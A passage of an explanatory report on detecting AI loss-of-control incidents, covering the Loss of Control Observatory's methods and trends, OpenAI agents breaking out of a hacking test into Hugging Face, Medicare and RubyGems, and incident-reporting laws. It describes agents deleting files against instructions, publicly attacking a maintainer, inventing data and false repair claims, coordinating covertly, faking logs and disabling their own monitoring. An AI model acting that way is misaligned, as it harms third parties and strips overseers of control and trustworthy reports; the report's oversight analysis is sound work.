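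A developer can't see conversations with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, when someone runs it on a private computer, so it can't flag, review or report them. Any warning about these users depends on what they tell other people or do outside the chat, such as buying materials or testing a weapon. Lowering OpenAI's reporting threshold can't help detect them, and it gives cautious plotters another reason to switch to private models. But some attackers aren't cautious. Van Rootselaar went back to ChatGPT even though she knew OpenAI had banned her for what she wrote.

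## Tracking AI misbehavior from what users post online

Developers who review chats are looking for dangerous users, but users can notice when an AI system acts against its instructions. Many people now use agents, which are AI systems that can run commands, send messages and change files without asking permission at each step. Some post screenshots when an agent does something it shouldn't, and the Loss of Control Observatory collects these posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

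These users know what they told the agent to do, and they usually report events, such as losing their files, that are easier to confirm than intent. But the Observatory also tries to judge why the events happened. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what users or developers want. They also counted cases that showed only the conflict or only the concealment, calling the whole group "scheming-related" incidents.

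### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched X for posts from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026, that mentioned AI together with a term suggesting scheming or a reaction such as shock or fear. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

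| Stage | What remained | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts | |
| Pre-screening by a cheap model | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| Score of 5 or more from a stronger model | 895 posts | 0.5% |
| Removal of duplicates | 698 incidents | 78% |

The paper's summary calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but they are only posts with an image or link that the cheap model flagged.

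A score of 5 means that a transcript or screenshot clearly shows the behavior, and scheming or something related to it is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The evidence may still be partial, or the behavior minor. The researchers prompted the model to choose the lower score when in doubt and to mark down jokes, simple mistakes and cases in which the user had tricked the AI into misbehaving. Posts without a transcript should have scored zero, but at least one, about an agent that published malicious software packages, got through. It did show an email exchange that the researchers thought looked authentic.

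Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The total therefore depends heavily on the cutoff. A minimum score of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a minimum of 7 would have left only 30.

### What the researchers checked

To test the scoring, two human experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which counts large disagreements more heavily. The kappa between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts' consensus, the highest of the nine models, and its scores were also the most consistent when the posts were rated again.

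This shows that the model can apply the scale about as consistently as an expert, but it does not give a false-positive rate for the 698 incidents. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of the behaviors they were looking for, whereas in the real data only one post in 205 passed. If 10% of the 895 posts that passed were irrelevant, the model would have wrongly passed about 0.05% of all irrelevant posts. If 70% were irrelevant, it would have wrongly passed about 0.34%. A test on 52 posts can't distinguish between these two rates, even though the Observatory's count would be mostly right at the lower rate and mostly wrong at the higher one.

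The experts also saw only the post and its images, so a misleading screenshot could lead them and the model to the same wrong conclusion. A better test would be to pick 100 of the 698 incidents at random, ask the posters for complete logs, and have engineers work out what happened. Doing the same with a sample of rejected posts would show how many real incidents the models missed.

To remove duplicates, software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, leaving 690 groups. The researchers describe a manual review of every group with three or more posts, which raised the total to 698. But they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for "manual review", so it is unclear how much of this checking people did themselves.

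At least one of the corrections looks wrong. The review split a group of five posts about Replit, an AI coding service, into five incidents, but the posts seem to describe only two Replit incidents. According to the paper, two posts were about the deletion of one company's database, two were about the wiping of one codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of failures by several products. The apparent mistake barely changes the total, but it occurred in the small part of the data that had an extra check.

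### What the agents did

The only incident to score 8 involved matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib's code, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The owner later shared the agent's standing instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

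This incident is better corroborated than most of the others. The code submission and the blog post were public, the target wrote his own account, and the owner released the instructions, so the evidence does not depend on one user's screenshot.

In another case, an agent built with OpenClaw, a free framework for personal AI agents, deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. This one event accounted for 112 of the 895 high-scoring posts, so leaving in duplicates would have badly distorted the count. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a command that deleted a service's entire online infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions.

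An incident from the summer of 2026 shows how details can change in retelling. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent had removed someone else from a class waiting list, apparently without its user's knowledge. Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI governance software, gives a fuller account. The man was fourth on the list and asked the agent whether it could move him up. It found that the booking system let anyone cancel other members' reservations, tried this on the person at the top of the list, and could not undo it. The man had not told the agent to remove anyone, but it did so while trying to move him up the list as he had asked.

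None of the incidents was catastrophic. Most of the harm was limited or reversible, but some people permanently lost their files. The most serious case in the data is a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot encouraged the delusions of a man involved in a murder-suicide. The researchers caution that even if the allegations are true, it is not clear that the chatbot was scheming.

### Whether misbehavior is increasing

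The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month of the study and 319 in the last, or 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed pre-screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. The change was also far too large to be random variation.

But the number of incidents that people post depends on three things:

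incidents posted = use of agents × misbehavior per use × chance that a user notices and posts it

If people used agents three times as much and were 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence of a problem, the count would rise 4.8-fold without any change in how the agents behaved. Use did grow during the study, as OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released models that were better at working as agents. Adjusting for the 1.7-fold rise in posts doesn't correct for this growth, because someone can complain about AI without having used an agent. The researchers acknowledge that wider use and changes in what people report could explain the trend.

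The later figures are less dramatic than the headlines about them suggest. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites a report the Observatory published on August 28, which counted 1,664 incidents in 2026 by August 9.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
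| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

Incidents nearly doubled between June and July, as news reports emphasized, but most of that increase made up for a fall of about half since the spring. The daily rate in early August was a record, but only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March. If misbehavior had kept growing as fast as it seemed to in the winter, the summer figures would have been many times higher.

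Nobody has explained the dip in June. Agents may have behaved better, or users may have become bored with posting about a familiar problem. The count can't show which, just as the growing number of terrorism-related SARs couldn't show whether the US faced more terrorists. Eastern Eye also reported that a growing share of incidents fell into the higher severity categories. This is somewhat better evidence than a rising total because a share doesn't automatically increase when more people post, though it could still increase if users stopped posting minor problems.

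Measuring how often agents misbehave requires knowing how much people use them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say only developers' internal monitoring could provide the rate of misbehavior. Each month, a developer could publish the number of confirmed incidents per million agent tasks for each model without revealing any user's conversations.

### Fakes, malfunctions and confessions

Anyone can edit a screenshot, and an alarming one attracts attention on X. The researchers say that links to shared chats can't be faked, but many agents run in a programmer's command window and produce no such link. The scoring model checked for signs of jokes, scams and implausible claims, which should remove careless fakes but not convincing ones. The paper reproduces one screenshot, which the researchers say they could not verify, where a Claude model appears to hide its reasoning from a second model that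 summarizes it for users.

They compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report side effects from medicines. Regulators can't confirm every report either, but together the reports can still reveal a pattern worth investigating. The comparison is a fair defense of using the posts to find problems, but a weaker one of the exact count, because whether each incident is counted depends on a judgment about evidence that nobody has checked.

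Many of the posts also rely on an AI system's confession. An agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard and invented data to make the repair look real. When its user objected, it replied, "I was rushing to fix the feed so you'd stop being angry," according to Common Dreams (2026). The false claims and invented data are evidence of what the agent did, but its explanation is much weaker evidence of why, because a language model accused of lying can produce a plausible motive whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly warn that some incidents depend on a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect the process that led to its actions.

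The hardest distinction is between scheming and ordinary malfunction. In one case, a user told Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache of temporary files, and it deleted everything on his D: drive, including years of photographs, as a badly written program could have done. The researchers instructed the scoring model to assume a simple error when in doubt, but they concede that poor understanding may explain the most harmful incidents better than hidden goals do.

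Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Common Dreams that companies were marketing AI for "tasks they're not well suited to perform", and blamed them for overstating what it could do. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" makes software sound human and obscures more important issues. Both criticisms weaken the claim that the incidents show AI systems with goals of their own. They do much less to undermine the Observatory as a way of detecting loss of control, because an agent that deletes a drive against its user's wishes has exceeded its authorized limits whatever the reason. An engineer needs to know the cause to decide what to fix, but can investigate it after the report arrives.

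### What users do not see or post

Most of the incidents recorded in 2026 came from software developers who posted about their work. They use agents heavily and can tell when one has done something odd. Someone who asks an agent to plan a holiday may never look at what it did, and a hospital or bank may forbid its staff to post screenshots. The Observatory monitors only X, although its researchers expect Reddit and the code-hosting site GitHub to have many more cases.

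A more serious gap is that users can post only about misbehavior they notice. The data therefore includes only agents that failed to hide what they did or never tried. If future systems become better at deceiving people, the number of posts could fall while the danger rises.

Users also can't see the agents that developers run internally, including those involved in OpenAI's incidents of 2026. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*). The Observatory had recorded 1,664 that year. The companies may have used a much broader definition, but the gap suggests public posts capture only a small share of what developers can find in their own records.

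*AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Observatory has asked for companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, and for governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily. The Observatory's data support disclosure better than emergency powers. They show that outsiders are missing information, but none of the recorded incidents was severe enough to justify shutting down a service used by millions of people.

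### Databases built from news reports

Two older projects collect a much wider range of AI incidents, including discrimination, fraud and accidents. The AI Incident Database groups news reports about each event under a numbered entry. It added 148 entries between May and July 2026, or about 49 a month (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Observatory recorded six times as many in July alone, all of one kind. Only some of the database's entries are about AI systems acting against instructions. Entry 1697, by contrast, is about a California police officer who used license-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing.

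Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the database contained only a small fraction of their 698 incidents, but they don't give a number. This is because newspapers rarely cover a programmer who loses some files and restores them from a backup. But a reporter or editor has usually looked into a story before it reaches the database, so its entries should be more reliable than a screenshot that only a language model has assessed.

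The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, says its monitor, which scans news automatically, lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards. That size is a poor guide to its coverage of loss of control, because it logged the Observatory's entire July total of more than 300 events as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry's AI-generated explanation also makes the events seem much worse than they were. It lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, although the Observatory had said that most of the incidents caused no significant harm.

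Several of these projects use automated sorting, but few have tested it thoroughly. A tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also uses language models to classify incidents. Its staff tested whether the models matched human experts in a pilot with eight models, two reviewers and just 10 incidents, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

Posts on X can appear within minutes of an event, while databases can take days, weeks or months to add it. This speed is the Observatory's main potential advantage in emergencies, and it could also make the Observatory faster than legal reporting, which often allows companies several days. So far the speed is mostly theoretical, because the paper analyzed old posts and the Observatory published its July figures four weeks after the month ended. An emergency service would need staff on duty who could contact the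 user, check the logs and reach the developer the same day.

If researchers matched the Observatory's incidents with news-based entries of the same type, they could estimate how many incidents both sources had missed, as ecologists do when they catch, mark and recapture animals. If one list had 300 incidents, the other had 20, and four appeared on both, the longer list would include a fifth of the incidents on the shorter one. If it also included a fifth of all detectable incidents, the total would be about 1,500. The true total would probably be higher, because dramatic posts are likely to become news stories and so appear on both lists. The estimate would also leave out anything that no user or journalist could have seen.

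### A proposed warning scale

Governments need more than a count of incidents to decide when to act. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose using a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts first list the signs they would expect to see before a threat emerges, then watch for documented examples. The paper, published in February by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, attempts to avoid shutdown, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and a gradual loss of safe behavior after release.

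The evidence then determines a warning level:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the signs has appeared |
| 1 | Signs appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
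| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

A shared scale could help engineers and officials discuss the same evidence, and it separates laboratory findings from what happens to real users. But its levels have no numerical thresholds. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. By then, the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in real use. Repeated deletions by coding agents from different companies look like the consistent pattern in Level 3, and a lost production database is arguably the measurable harm in Level 4. Reasonable analysts could therefore rate that summer's incidents anywhere from Level 2 to Level 4, much as police in the US pilot sites disagreed about how suspicious something had to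 be.

The institute could reduce the disagreement by publishing worked examples with the level each deserves, and by asking several analysts to rate new incidents independently. It would also help to rate harm and intent separately. Analysts can easily confirm that a database was deleted, but to identify strategic concealment they have to judge why the system acted as it did. An incident can also cause serious harm without showing any notable intent.

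Verma (December 2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The warning scale is vulnerable to the same problem because an agent that hides its actions well leaves no incident to count. The official level could therefore stay at 2 while the risk was rising.

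## How the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

Most people who post about misbehaving agents on X run those agents themselves. In the most serious incidents of 2026, OpenAI was running the agents internally, often in training or tests, so there was no user to post a screenshot. Other organizations had a chance to notice when the agents got into their computers, but only OpenAI could notice misbehavior that stayed on its own computers.

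| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who noticed first | When OpenAI told the victim | When OpenAI's role became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a software library | May 11 | RubyGems staff, by May 12 | Not before September 11 | September 11 |
| Australian Medicare data portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 10 | By September 24 |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | July 20 | July 21 |
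| OpenAI's research computers | July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring software, July 19 | No outside victim | August 5 |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Over a weekend in July, OpenAI agents ran commands on dozens of its servers, took credentials and copied some private data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, and the agents were looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

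Hugging Face detected the intruders without knowing who they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the break-in. The company announced the break-in on July 16, at most five days after the agents first ran commands on its servers, and reported it to law enforcement. It may have lost some time because the attack came on a weekend. It listed several improvements, including an alert that would reach a staff member within minutes "any day of the week".

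Hugging Face then tried to use commercial AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the providers' misuse filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It used an open-weight model instead. The blocks were false positives, since the filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. OpenAI had switched off its own filters of this kind for the test that led to the break-in.

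On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity on the company's research computers, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

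OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21 and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its systems. The same statement said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the activity on OpenAI's own computers. However, Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in three days before OpenAI's alert.

The two companies solved the case by comparing records, which is what the designers of the US police system had hoped fusion centers would do. The work took about a day because credentials and server names can be matched exactly, whereas it can be unclear whether two descriptions of a suspicious man refer to the same person. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date when Hugging Face found the server name. If Hugging Face's staff had it by July 16 and recognized it, a call to OpenAI could have stopped the tests before the agents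 took control of part of OpenAI's research system on July 19.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI had better chances than Hugging Face to notice the danger, and had them earlier. Its technical report describes three:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to the hacking test and found that the agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
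- On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal server, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7.

These three warnings came roughly six weeks, two weeks and six days before the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, but staff had seen a message board in May and again in June. As with the call to the FBI about Nikolas Cruz, people had noticed and reported the problem, and the failure came when others decided how to respond.

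These warnings were probably easy to dismiss because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alarm about scanning looks like normal test activity. Staff needed to know whether the agents had left the area where they were allowed to hack, and the unauthorized internet access in May was strong evidence that some agents could leave it.

Employees outside the security staff may also have had concerns. The AI Incident Database entry on the break-in lists a New York Times article headlined "OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security". Employees can report things that no outsider sees, but their reports help only if someone with the authority to stop a test listens.

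The agents could also have warned people. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer website that draws on METR's data, quotes three agents that raised the idea of warning humans in their written reasoning. METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried. People who plan an attack often reveal it by telling a friend or a recruit, but these agents shared their plans with hundreds of other agents and no one at OpenAI learned of the plans from them. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning in its records, and its technical report concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

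### Three months to reach the Australian government

In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

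Emails and text messages released to parliament show the delays in reporting the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on September 10, and the prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days later.

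| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

The first delay is the easiest to excuse, because finding one intrusion among billions of runs is hard. OpenAI probably looked only because of the Hugging Face break-in. If so, Hugging Face's alert in July indirectly exposed the Medicare breach too. The second delay is harder to defend. OpenAI may have needed time to check what the agent had taken, but it could have told the agency about the intrusion while it was still checking.

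OpenAI sent its email, which described a "security vulnerability", to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours, until staff made their daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim the following Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, September 15. The urgent report had gone into a queue meant for routine ones, much as the warning about Cruz had gone to a phone line that also took reports of fraud. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had promised Canada a direct point of contact with its police. A similar arrangement with Australia's cybersecurity officials would probably have saved several days, but it would not have shortened the months of delay before OpenAI sent the email.

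Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been compromised. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Albanese complained OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach.

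The Australians could have found evidence of the break-in themselves, because the agent had sent the portal's server instructions that no ordinary visitor would send and had left a small test file on it. Information Age's timeline has no entry for either agency between June 19 and September 10. But one agent that breaks in briefly and damages nothing is much harder to spot than hundreds of agents working through a weekend. The two agencies could also each see only half of what the agent did that morning, and failed attempts on a single website are too common to justify warning every other department.

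### What outside researchers found

On May 11, someone flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of malicious packages. According to Heaton (2026), in *AI agents attacked RubyGems, and nobody noticed for months*, RubyGems staff announced a "major malicious attack" on May 12 and suspended new sign-ups for four days, but researchers at the time could not work out what the attack was for. The title is misleading, since RubyGems noticed the attack almost at once, but it took months to find out who was behind it.

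Four months after the attack on RubyGems, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed it to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They relied entirely on the public packages that the attackers had uploaded. Many had "oai" in their name, author field or email address. OpenAI had also confirmed that another group of agents, which had left messages on disused wikis, was its own, and the attackers had fetched files in much the same way as that group.

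An outsider could therefore have suspected OpenAI in May. But the letters "oai" were weak evidence, because anyone could have typed them into a form, including a criminal trying to mislead investigators. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogged about the findings, thought the similarity to the wiki agents was the most convincing evidence. Researchers didn't publish their report on the wikis until early September. Within about a week they had used it to explain the RubyGems incident, so disclosing one incident earlier would probably have exposed the other sooner.

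Willison thought OpenAI had either been unable to find the RubyGems attack in its own logs or had known about it and chosen not to tell RubyGems. The first explanation is closer to what people familiar with the matter told reporters. They said OpenAI employees did not realize their agents were responsible until the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered the activity, according to 财联社's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), an article by a Chinese financial news service. If so, OpenAI missed an attack that had shut down sign-ups at a major software library, even though it had already searched billions of runs and found the Medicare breach that way.

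According to the same article, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller said that OpenAI agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts on May 13 and sent odd files to the company's servers. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered that day's events and that it had told Hugging Face privately about the related activity. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the activity in May. He may be right, but OpenAI also let the tests continue after clearer warnings in June and early July.

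The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also left evidence that stayed public for more than two months. Three people at Parse, a small software company, learned on September 11 that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June, and they started looking for other traces. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes what they and their colleagues found. The agents had stored coded fragments of their attack programs on a public link-shortening website, and the researchers reassembled more than 80,000 of them. They told Hugging Face on September 21 and OpenAI on September 24, and published their findings the next day. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such websites but had not known about this collection of links.

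Anyone could in principle have found these links in July, but even the researchers, who knew which month to search and what to look for, had to scan millions of links to find them. The operator of the link-shortening site was better placed to notice them, because a sudden rush of almost a million coded links looks unusual even to someone who can't read them.

Outsiders found the agents that were conspicuous or careless, but they would have missed one that used a stolen password once and left nothing on a public website. OpenAI said in late July that its review was finding a small number of accounts on other companies' services that agents had accessed with exposed credentials, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Some of those owners may have had no other way to learn of the access.

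### Incidents on OpenAI's own computers

OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm on July 19 at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. If agents can reach the detector that monitors them, it may fail during an incident, although nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that these agents tried to disable it.

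OpenAI responded fairly quickly after the alert. But some of the agents regained access using material left from an intrusion on July 13, in which other agents stole a key that let them create administrator credentials. No one at OpenAI noticed the theft for six days. Hugging Face took less time to detect agents, though it had no reason to expect them.

On October 20, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. ABC News covered the disclosure under the headline "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring". No victim or outside security researcher could have reported either case. To catch an agent that interferes with a monitor, a company needs a second monitor that the agent can't reach, or a person who notices that the expected records have stopped arriving.

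Independent investigators can check such incidents only with the developer's help. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they read dated from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the July 19 events or how OpenAI had detected and handled the attack. The account of which employees saw the message board in May and June, and why nobody stopped the tests, therefore comes from OpenAI.

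METR wrote that, while drafting, it was aware that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in. It said this had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. It wants developers to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

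## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

OpenAI voluntarily announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. California already required AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but state officials concluded that this one didn't qualify. New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed reporting laws, and they face the same problem of deciding which events a company must report.

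### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A developer must report any of these four events to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES):

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
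- A model causes a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or an escape from control.
- Developers lose control of a model and it injures or kills someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

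The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The EU's AI Act requires incident reports for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train poses this risk. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds exact deadlines for the reports.

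| | California | New York | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What counts | The four events above | Largely the same as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights |
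| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who reads the reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the government must publish or pass on | Anonymous totals, sent each year to the legislature and governor | An annual report | No regular public report on these incidents |
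| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Act has separate reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal left the reporting duty for general-purpose models in place.

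The state laws could also change. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to propose a national standard that would override many of them. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, described the order as a threat to laws that protect the public. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026. SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting standard instead.

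### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The agents had broken into another company's servers and copied private data, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Whether the rule on deception applied is less clear. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so the exclusion doesn't cover its evaluation, contrary to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local reported that METR's investigation found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the break-in if the deception also demonstrated a "materially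 increased catastrophic risk", but the law doesn't explain how to measure such an increase.

Two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether faked logs meet that standard. The company also makes the first judgment about its own model. A standard based on observable events would leave less room for argument. For example, the law could require developers to report every time an agent enters another organization's computers without permission.

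Legislators narrowed the definition before passing the bill. An analysis by the California Legislature lists changes that limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Under the narrower definition, a company doesn't have to report the theft of its model's weights unless someone is hurt. The thief might use the model in an attack months later, and by the time the company has to report the theft, it may be too late for the state to do much about it.

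A Cal OES spokesperson defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Requiring companies to report every odd action by an agent could indeed bring in tens of thousands of reports. But the state could read far more reports than it now requires. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A small team could read 80 reports in a week or two.

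Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, which could have checked whether a company was noticing its own incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed both bills but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. At a hearing in late October, legislators promised a "comprehensive" package of AI bills for the next session, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

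### Shorter deadlines would not have been enough

A reporting deadline helps only if the company has discovered the incident and the law covers it. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in one day after making the connection, well within every deadline in the table. It reportedly didn't know that its agents had attacked RubyGems until outsiders found out, so no deadline would have started running before then.

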